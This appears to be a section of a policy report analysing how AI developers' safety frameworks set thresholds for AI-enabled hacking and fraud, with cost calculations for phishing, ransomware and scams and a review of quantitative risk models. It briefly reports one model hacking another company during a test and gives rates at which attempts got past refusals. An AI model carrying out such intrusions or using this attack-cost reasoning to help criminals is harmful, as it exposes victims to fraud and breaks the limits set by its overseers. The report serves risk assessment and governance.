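Magic, a startup that builds coding models, has the clearest numerical threshold, but whether a model crosses it depends on which costs testers count. If an expert paid $62 an hour needs 40 hours to find one serious flaw, that flaw costs $2,480. In Carlini and colleagues' test of browser extensions, a serious flaw cost $90 in model fees, or about $1,200 if a person spent an hour checking each report. The model cuts the cost 28-fold and crosses Magic's threshold if testers count only fees, but it only halves the cost if they also count checking (own calculations).

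The choice of outcome can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the Braunschweig experiment, automation at the lower wage cut the cost per tailored email by a factor of about 21 but the cost per click by a factor of only nine, because the human-written emails drew more clicks (own calculations). A tenfold threshold for phishing would therefore have been crossed on cost per email but not on cost per click.

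OpenAI's time test required only timing enough participants. In RAND's hacking trial, novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, so the test's result would have depended on whom OpenAI counted as an operator. Jackson and colleagues describe the test as a sign of a high-risk model, but OpenAI attached it to the "Medium" level, at which the company could still release a model. They found no stated reason for the test's removal.

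Meta's month of expert work mostly measures difficulty, and Meta accounts for cost through its comparison with the black market. A month's work costs about $10,000 per person at $62 an hour, or $40,000 at the $250 an hour in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs (own calculations). Black-market prices are probably a better measure than either wage because criminals pay them, though they change often and are hard to verify.

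xAI's figures describe a catastrophe, which testers can't observe before releasing a model. They would have to estimate how much the model raises its probability, and Google DeepMind's current wording calls for a similar estimate of expected harm. For hacking, according to Jackson and colleagues, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" and planned to publish more thresholds later.

### How the cost tests disappeared

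*Strengthening cyber resilience* explains OpenAI's current "High" level as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to assist meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. Both tasks are difficult, and a model that let one criminal run a simple attack on 10,000 small businesses might do neither. Without that explanation, the level could be read as a test of cost, because OpenAI's stated concern is that removing bottlenecks would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, as happens when per-target cost falls.

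OpenAI gave this explanation in December 2025, when it expected new models to reach the level soon. It cited scores on a hacking exercise as evidence of progress. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the scores had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These scores don't measure how much each solution cost.

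Google DeepMind's change was more explicit. Its February 2025 framework had a separate level for models that could make attacks on organizations with weak security drastically cheaper. The company reasoned that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, and that automation would make them cheaper and allow them at scale. The current framework has a single hacking level, for high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) said it revised its levels in September 2025 to identify the critical threats that warrant the strictest measures.

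In April 2026 the company added a lower tier for significant but less than severe risks. Cheap attacks on many small victims would fit naturally in that tier, but so far it covers only risks from weapons such as biological and chemical ones, from AI research, and from misaligned models.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic still use cost in their thresholds for automating AI research. Google DeepMind has a level for a model that can, at roughly comparable total cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could replace all the company's research staff at no more than about five times the cost. These comparisons are easier than those for attacks because each company knows what its own researchers cost. An attacker's labor may cost almost nothing, as with a captive scam worker, or hundreds of dollars an hour.

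### Where fraud and phishing fit

Meta has the clearest fraud threshold. A model would meet it by running a long scam from start to finish, including moving the money, for much less than black-market services cost. In the scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, even a model that did all the chatting, replacing 87% of the staff, would not meet the threshold, because people would still have to extract and launder the money.

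Microsoft mentions phishing in its description of the "Medium" level, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces. A model at this level helps a low-skilled attacker by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets and planning, but it does not carry out the attack. A model that ran entire phishing campaigns would go beyond "Medium" without necessarily reaching "High," which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

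OpenAI's first framework came close to describing per-target cost. OpenAI observed that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost. OpenAI compared a model at the "Medium" level of persuasion to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" and named scams and spear phishing among the uses. The current framework leaves persuasion to OpenAI's usage rules and investigations of misuse.

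Under its current framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Tailored fraud counts as new, a criterion that takes cost into account, because nobody could buy individually researched emails for three cents in 2021. It does not count as severe, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, including those that didn't involve AI, totaled $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion, the low end of that threshold (own calculation). Fraud losses also build up over many separate crimes, which leaves time to respond.

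xAI's $1 billion is a much lower bar, and the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 nearly reached it. But those losses came from 22,364 complaints averaging about $40,000 each (own calculation), whereas xAI's figure refers to catastrophic events such as cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. An automated romance scam could fit that description if the total harm were severe enough. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. An earlier version of the policy mentioned sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's separate compliance framework sorts AI-enabled hacking into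 tiers of risk.

The companies restrict fraud by other means. OpenAI's broader safeguards cover harms below its severe level, and Anthropic's usage policy applies to risks short of catastrophe. But a steep fall in the cost of fraud would not oblige either company to strengthen those safeguards before a release, whereas reaching a threshold would.

### The case for measuring cost

A model can help criminals reach far more people even if it can't solve harder problems than its predecessor. In the example based on Herley's work, cutting the cost of a scam conversation from $10 to $1 increased the number of people who paid by a factor of 2.4, though the conversations were no more persuasive. A new model that matched its predecessor's test scores at a tenth of the price could have the same effect without crossing a threshold based on peak capability.

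A company might not repeat its tests after a large price cut. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model after significant changes to its availability, such as publishing the weights or adding major features. A large price cut could arguably count as such a change, but OpenAI doesn't list it as an example.

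Criminals also have little reason to pay for more skill than a job needs. The NCSC found that the attackers behind the "marked rise" since September 2026 were exploiting known weaknesses, and that some used open models. During the same period, OpenAI was restricting access to a model because it could find unknown weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies that focus on novel, improbable attacks may overlook common techniques that AI improves gradually. The autumn's attacks fit that warning well, but it is unclear how much cheap models added without a count of the attacks that would have happened anyway.

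### The case for measuring peak capability

An attacker who needs to succeed only once gains much more from a better chance of success than from a lower cost. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, has a 1% chance of success and would be worth $1 billion to the attacker if it succeeded. A model that cuts the cost to $100,000 saves the attacker $900,000. A model that raises the chance of success to 10% increases the expected gain by $90 million, 100 times as much (own calculations). In a related argument for its "Critical" level, OpenAI says that attacks using new flaws or methods are generally the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable.

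GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability. Further tests settled the question by September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

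In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI says Astra used far fewer tokens than Sol but gives no cost per successful attack. It didn't need that figure for this purpose, because a hostile government that wanted such an attack would probably pay whatever the model cost.

A peak-capability threshold also gives earlier warning than a cost threshold. GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 at Carlini and colleagues' password search for less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. After a similar fall, an attack that costs $10,000 when a model first achieves it would cost less than $100 (own calculation). A company that waited for the attack to become cheap would have to add safeguards to a model already in wide use, and if it had published the weights, it could not add them.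 A company can therefore use tests of what a model can do at any price to forecast what attackers will soon be able to do cheaply, as long as someone records what the first success cost.

Another objection to measuring cost is that it depends on the software around the model, but peak scores do too. The Braunschweig team saved computing time by having a small model do most of the reading, and a less careful setup would have made the same emails look more expensive. OpenAI treats a capability test as a lower bound because someone may later build better tools around the model. By the same reasoning, a measured cost is an upper bound, so this uncertainty is not a reason to prefer either measure.

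A cost *ratio* is less reliable than either, because testers also have to estimate what the work costs without AI. In the 101-person experiment, automated emails are about 20 times cheaper than human ones if a person spends half an hour on each target, but no cheaper if a person writes one email for the whole group (own calculations). A company could move its result from above a tenfold threshold to well below it by changing that one assumption.

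The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold for hacking. It considers them easier to measure than risk thresholds, though less direct. Ease of measurement is a reasonable argument for using them to decide when a model could enable a rare disaster. The argument is weaker for fraud, because the money and labor spent per target are among the easiest things to measure.

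### Three-cent emails and the choice of baseline

Any threshold for savings or uplift needs a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. Google DeepMind measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 to decide which risks count as new. Amazon compares a model with other public research and tools.

The Braunschweig emails show how much the estimated cost reduction depends on the baseline. Each email cost $0.64 by hand at the lower wage and $0.03 with small open-weight models. If a new frontier model could produce them for $0.01 each, the cost would be 64 times lower than by hand but only three times, or two cents per email, lower than with the open-weight models (own calculations).

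A tenfold threshold for the cost of writing tailored emails is of little use today, whichever baseline a company picks. If the baseline predates generative AI, almost any competent new model would cross the threshold, even one worse than the models criminals can already download. If the baseline is current tools, a new model would have to produce an email for $0.003 to cross it, which would save the attacker less than three cents per email.

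Another weakness of using current tools as the baseline is that, as Jackson and colleagues argue, comparing each model with earlier AI can make a growing danger look like acceptable progress. If four successive models each halve the cost of an attack, the cost falls 16-fold in total, but no single model crosses a tenfold threshold (own calculation). A fixed baseline is therefore better for tracking how much cheaper crime has become, though the best available substitute is still the right comparison for judging what one more release would add.

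Google DeepMind defines its capability levels relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Comparing with other models is reasonable for a single decision, but over time, each weakly protected model that reaches the public makes the next one easier to justify.

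A frontier model can still make tailored phishing much more profitable by raising the success rate. Suppose a click is worth $5. An open-weight email that costs three cents and draws clicks from 10% of recipients earns 47 cents on average. If a better model matched the 24% click rate of the handwritten emails, the attacker could pay 73 cents per email and earn the same amount (own calculation). At that price, testers who looked only at the cost of each email would conclude that the better model was 24 times worse for the attacker.

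The other large gains would come from automating later stages. Once chatting costs a scam compound nothing, halving the labor needed for all the remaining work would double each remaining worker's output. Evaluators should therefore compare the cost of the whole attack per payment received when the attacker uses a new model with the same cost when the attacker uses the best open-weight model. This comparison would show a difference if the new model persuades more victims or helps launder money, but little difference if it only writes the same email for a cent less.

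### What a threshold on one company's model can do

If a company's safeguards make its model too hard to use, a criminal can switch to another. The safeguards can therefore raise the attacker's per-target cost by at most the model's advantage over the best substitute. For a three-cent email, that advantage is close to zero. If the better model in the last example also cost three cents per email, its advantage would be 70 cents per target (own calculation).

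How much safeguards hinder an attacker depends on whether the attacker has to defeat them repeatedly. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success with Astra, compared with 2.4 with Sol (own calculation). If each target requires a new attempt, the cost per victim of getting past refusals is almost five times as high with Astra as with Sol.

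The developers acknowledge that one company can do little alone. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind likewise says that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

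OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other developer. For tailored emails, such a rule would already permit very weak safeguards, since users can remove any safeguards the open-weight models have.

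Open models have further to go in advanced hacking, so one company's threshold can give defenders more time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after one of its models hacked another company during a test and Astra showed signs of "Critical" capability. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes the present as a limited window for strengthening defenses before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers will later be able to find cheaply.

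A company that hosts its own model can also watch how people use it. OpenAI discovered the Cambodian scam network through the network's ChatGPT accounts, which it then banned. The network could move to an open-weight model for about the same price per message, but then nobody would see its fake identities or records of workers' debts. Very strict refusals might therefore deprive investigators of some evidence while saving few victims.

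A cost threshold would matter most when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights. A company can raise the price of a hosted model, restrict it or withdraw it, but published weights remain available permanently and become part of the baseline for every later release. Before publishing weights, a developer could test how far they would reduce the cost per payment compared with the weights already available. Jackson and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek, two major Chinese developers of open-weight models, had neither published a safety framework nor signed a voluntary commitment to do so.

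## Risk models that turn attack costs into expected harm

A test might show that a new model halves what a scammer spends to obtain each payment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many more people lose money as a result and how much they lose. Three proposals published between December 2025 and July 2026 describe ways to estimate this harm so that a developer could compare it with a limit. Their dollar estimates depend on judgment about how many more attacks follow when each one gets cheaper. A measured per-target cost could replace part of that judgment.

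### Nine scenarios and four factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organization SaferAI, divides AI-assisted hacking into nine scenarios. They range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoice payments to states that spy on defense contractors. In each scenario, four factors determine the annual harm:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

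An attacker has to get through every stage, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and copying the data, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one.

The researchers first estimated each factor assuming that AI gives criminals negligible help. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find in real software.

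For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine security experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level for each factor. They discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. This process takes experts weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

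Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, were up to 70% lower. A fall in per-target cost should affect those quantities most, so the simulated experts are least reliable for estimating its effect.

The benchmarks are also poorly suited to fraud. Neither tests deception, so in the phishing scenario a model's performance on hacking tasks stands in for how well it helps attackers fool people. That scenario showed the largest increase in harm from the AI of late 2025. A measured click rate and cost per payment would be far more direct evidence.

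### Ten groups, 200 attacks each

The ransomware scenario shows where the numbers come from. It covers companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

| Factor | Estimate without AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 groups | About 700 criminals or groups rent ransomware. Some 200 are ten-person groups, and about 10 of those attack companies of this size in the way the scenario describes |
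| Attempts | 200 per group per year | Mainly labor, at about five person-days per attempt |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine stages, with chances from 50% to 90% each |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who refuse, plus $650,000 to recover |

Multiplying the four gives the annual harm:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

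This is the harm without AI. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total was almost the same, at $103 million, and with a model that could solve every benchmark task, it was $196 million. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the best Cybench score at about 93%, so for the factors tied to that benchmark, the $196 million figure is now closer to reality.

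The ranges are very wide. For late-2025 AI, the middle 90% of simulated outcomes runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

### What a cheaper attack changes

According to the SaferAI researchers, labor, not money, limits how many companies a ransomware group can attack. Software and servers cost a few thousand dollars a month, and the ransomware's developers take their share only when a victim pays. If six people work on attacks and each attempt takes five person-days, the group can make six attempts a week. The researchers halved that to allow for coordination, which gives about 150 attempts a year, then settled on 200 after considering records of past attacks.

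By the same reasoning, halving the labor per attempt would double the number of attempts. If nothing else changed, annual harm would rise to about $205 million (own calculation).

The simulated experts expected much less. They put the most likely number of attempts at about 215 a year with the AI of late 2025 and 250 with a model that solves every task. To explain such estimates, they cited the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. Those limits are real, but one case suggests the estimates are too low. The lone extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 hit at least 17 organizations in about a month, while the risk model's estimate for a group of ten without AI is about 13 successes a year (own calculation). But the extortionist stole data without locking files, which is easier, and may have been exceptional.

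Cheaper attempts affect the other three factors less directly. Higher profits may attract more groups. The chance of success rises if attackers prepare longer or try again, but falls if they pursue less promising targets. Damage per success falls if they shift to smaller companies.

The calculation leaves out that move to smaller victims because each scenario fixes the kind of victim. If a ransomware group starts attacking corner shops, the total for mid-sized companies stays the same. The researchers estimate "target uplift," but they define it as reaching larger and better-defended victims. All nine scenarios also concern attacks on organizations, so none covers a romance scammer who can now profitably target people with modest savings.

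### A $1 billion limit and $68 billion of added harm

Cybercrime did enormous damage before language models existed, so a useful limit has to apply to the harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues calculate it by subtraction:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

The model multiplies the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h). It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides that total among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals passwords, it assumes 80 million attempts, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion.

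The next scenario assumes that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It also assumes that the model adds 20% more phishing attempts, 12% of which succeed. These attempts add $19.2 billion in expected harm, and the ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion.

This calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it is narrower than the formula. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. Applying the same correction to all six kinds of attack whose success rate the researchers expect AI to raise would bring the total to about $164 billion (own calculations).

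Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a reference limit of $1 billion a year. They borrow the figure from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. How far a model exceeds the limit depends on who can use it:

| Access to the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Open to the public | $67.9 billion |
| Open to the public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
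| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To bring expected harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public model. The researchers chose the effect of each form of access, the number of attacks and the success rates themselves, so they present this figure as a target for auditors to check.

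Their proposed minimum threshold is based on whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network within 100 million tokens, not on these dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model crossed this threshold. A model crosses it when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, which is always true after a single completion. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

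The threshold misses most of the estimated harm. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, invoice fraud and ransomware against small businesses, which need much less skill than the 32-step attack. By the researchers' figures, a model that never completed that attack, and so never crossed the threshold, would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, roughly fifty times the reference limit. The division of harm among crimes is also an assumption, but keeping expected harm below a limit also requires testing models on cheap attacks that target many victims.

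The $67.9 billion estimate does not account for AI that helps defenders. If such tools prevented half of the added harm from the high-volume crimes, the total would be $43.1 billion. The estimate also compares the new model with a world without AI, though criminals can already use open-weight models.

### Revising an estimate when evidence arrives

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed basing hacking thresholds on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. When a test or a real incident reveals one value, a computer recalculates the probabilities of the others.

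Suppose evaluators think a new model is equally likely to add $500 million or $50 million of fraud a year, so expected harm is $275 million. They run a cost trial that has an 80% chance of a positive result if the higher figure is right and a 20% chance if the lower one is. A positive result raises the probability of the higher figure to 80% and expected harm to $410 million (own illustration). If the limit on expected harm were $400 million, a positive result would change the decision.

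Jackson and colleagues used phishing as their case study and examined how AI affects targeting, message volume and defenses. They do not propose a single threshold, but they want thresholds to be quantitative so that developers can tell when a model is getting close to one. SaferAI's researchers also used a Bayesian network, but a simplified one that cannot use success at one stage of an attack to revise the estimate for another.

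Evaluators could add per-target cost to such a network, with arrows to the number of attempts and the choice of victims. They would still have to specify how strongly cost affects each.

### Thirty-two times the targets, three times the money

One way to specify that response is to start from how much criminals could take from each person. The following derivation is this report's own illustration and is not from any of the three proposals.

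Let s be the chance that an attack on one person ends in a payment, c the per-target cost and v the amount the attacker would take. By the earlier profit rule, the attacker pursues everyone worth more than a cutoff x:

x = c / s

Now suppose that these amounts follow a power law with exponent 1.5, a pattern in which a few people are worth a great deal and many are worth little. The number of people worth more than x is then

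N(x) = A × x^(−1.5)

where A depends on the size of the population. Adding up the amounts for everyone above the cutoff gives the total value at risk:

V(x) = ∫ v × 1.5A × v^(−2.5) dv, from x to infinity = 3A × x^(−0.5)

If c falls tenfold and s stays the same, x also falls tenfold. The number of people worth attacking then rises by a factor of about 32 (10^1.5), but the total value at risk rises by a factor of only about 3.2 (10^0.5), because each newly exposed person has much less to take.

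For example, suppose 1% of attacks succeed and 1,000 people are worth more than $10,000 each:

| | Attack costs $100 | Attack costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| People worth attacking | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Average value per person | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Total value at risk | $30 million | $95 million |
| Expected losses | $300,000 | $950,000 |

The exponent of 1.5 is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. With an exponent of 1.2, a tenfold fall in cost makes 16 times as many people worth attacking and raises the value at risk 1.6-fold. With an exponent of 2, the same fall makes 100 times as many people worth attacking and raises the value at risk tenfold.

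Expected losses are the success rate times the value at risk. With an exponent of 1.5, they are proportional to

s^1.5 / c^0.5

so a given percentage change in the success rate affects losses three times as strongly as the same change in cost. A tenfold fall in cost raises losses about as much as a 2.2-fold rise in success.

In Braunschweig, automated emails cost 21 times less than handwritten ones at the lower wage but drew clicks 2.4 times less often. If the value of a click followed this power law, switching entirely to automation would make about 26 times as many people worth emailing but multiply losses by only 1.2. An attacker who kept writing by hand to the richest victims and automated the rest would multiply losses by 1.7 (own calculations). A developer who measured only the 21-fold saving would greatly overestimate the added losses.

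### Where the power law fails

The derivation assumes that attackers can handle everyone worth attacking. If they could reach only 5,000 of the 31,600 people in the example, they would choose the richest, and the value at risk would rise 1.7-fold instead of 3.2-fold (own calculation). A limited supply of operators to complete romance scams, or of accounts to move stolen money, can restrict attackers in this way.

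It also assumes that attackers can see how much each person is worth to them. Herley thought they often can't. In that case, a tenfold fall in cost might change nothing, or it might expose an entire group at once.

Defenses will probably adapt as well. If better filters and more suspicious recipients cut the success rate by 54%, total losses return to their level before the tenfold fall in cost. But ten times as many people would still be worth attacking, and 4.6 times as many would lose money (own calculations). Total losses could therefore stay the same while attacks shift from a few large thefts to many small ones.

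Finally, the power law stops holding once everyone is worth attacking, because cheaper attacks then add no new targets. Some costs per victim also stay the same however cheap the conversation becomes. If moving each payment costs $500, nobody who would lose less than that is worth attacking.

### From a cost curve to a threshold decision

Evaluators could turn a cost measurement into a threshold decision in five steps (own proposal):

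1. Measure the cost and success rate of each stage of the attack, with the new model and with the best tools criminals already have.
2. Calculate the cutoff for each and estimate how many people lie above it, using data on savings or past losses where possible.
3. Reduce the number of attacks to what the slowest remaining stage can handle.
4. Estimate the harm in both cases and subtract the harm that existing tools already allow.
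5. Compare the difference with the limit, and report how uncertain it is.

An attacker pays for later stages only when earlier ones succeed. For an attack with three stages, the expected cost per target is

c₁ + p₁ × c₂ + p₁ × p₂ × c₃

where c is the cost of a stage and p its chance of success. The table applies this to an invented scam in which 5% of people reply to a message, 10% of those reach the final stage and 20% of those pay, so one target in 1,000 pays. It assumes that 30 million people could each lose at least $10,000 and uses the power law above (own calculations).

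| | By hand | Existing open model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Conversation, per reply | $50 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Final stage, per case | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Expected cost per target | $4.00 | $1.30 | $1.08 |
| Cutoff | $4,000 | $1,300 | $1,075 |
| People worth attacking | 119 million | 640 million | 851 million |
| Expected losses per year | $1.42 billion | $2.50 billion | $2.75 billion |

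Conversation costs a tenth as much with the new model as with the existing open model, but the total cost per target falls by only 17% because the final stage now accounts for most of it.

The new model would also send about 4.3 million cases a year to the final stage. If the criminals can handle only 3.6 million, they can attack 720 million people instead of 851 million, and losses reach $2.60 billion. That is about $100 million a year more than with the open model, well below a limit of $1 billion. If the baseline were work by hand, the same scam would add $1.17 billion and exceed the limit.

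In the third step, evaluators should check whether attackers have a way around the slowest stage. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues argue that the hardest stage limits the chance of success unless there are alternative routes. If two independent routes work 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time (own calculation). A scammer who can take cryptocurrency as well as bank transfers has the same advantage.

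Losses to victims can also far exceed the attacker's income. In SaferAI's ransomware example, recovery accounts for 80% of the damage (own calculation). The cutoff depends on what the attacker earns, but the harm in the fourth step has to include what victims spend on recovery.

### Soft estimates

A skeptic could object that this procedure turns guesses into a precise-looking number, and the existing models have several weaknesses that support this objection. SaferAI's researchers approached 43 experts to recruit nine. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance of completing an attack on a large company, 60% from AISI's simulated network and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the stages, and do not resolve the sevenfold difference. SaferAI's researchers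 advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

Trials can record minutes of labor, model fees and click rates, which would replace some of the guesses with measured costs. The number of potential victims and the capacity of the slowest stage would remain uncertain, but errors in them partly cancel when evaluators compare two tools. In the invented scam, the new model adds 4% to existing losses whether the market is as large as assumed or ten times larger. The added harm in dollars grows with the market, and in the larger one it would be about $1 billion, right at the limit (own calculations).

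Evaluators should therefore report which assumption would have to be wrong, and by how much, to reverse the decision. Here, the estimate of the market's size would have to be off by a factor of about ten, which is a large but possible error. A threshold based on test scores also depends on a judgment about how much harm a given score implies, but that judgment is usually unstated. SaferAI's researchers argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is a good reason to publish even poor estimates.

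### Small losses to many people

Total dollar losses understate the harm when cheap attacks reach poorer people, because a loss of $1,250 can make someone miss the rent, while a millionaire may barely notice it. In the invented scam, the new model adds about 80,000 victims a year, who lose an average of $1,250 each. This raises total losses by 4% but the number of victims by 12.5% (own calculations).

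Under the power law, the effect of a tenfold fall in cost depends heavily on the measure of harm. Total losses rise 3.2-fold. If we measure each loss as a share of the victim's wealth, and attackers take the same share from everyone, each victim counts equally and the harm rises 32-fold. Counting the square root of each loss is a compromise that gives a tenfold rise (own calculations). How to weight losses is an ethical choice that a cost trial can't settle.

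A developer could avoid choosing a single weight by setting two limits, one on added dollar losses and one on the number of additional people who lose, say, more than a month's income. SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk by deaths and serious injuries as well as by property damage. The second limit would require data on victims' incomes, and it would still not count people who spend weeks in a false romance but never pay.
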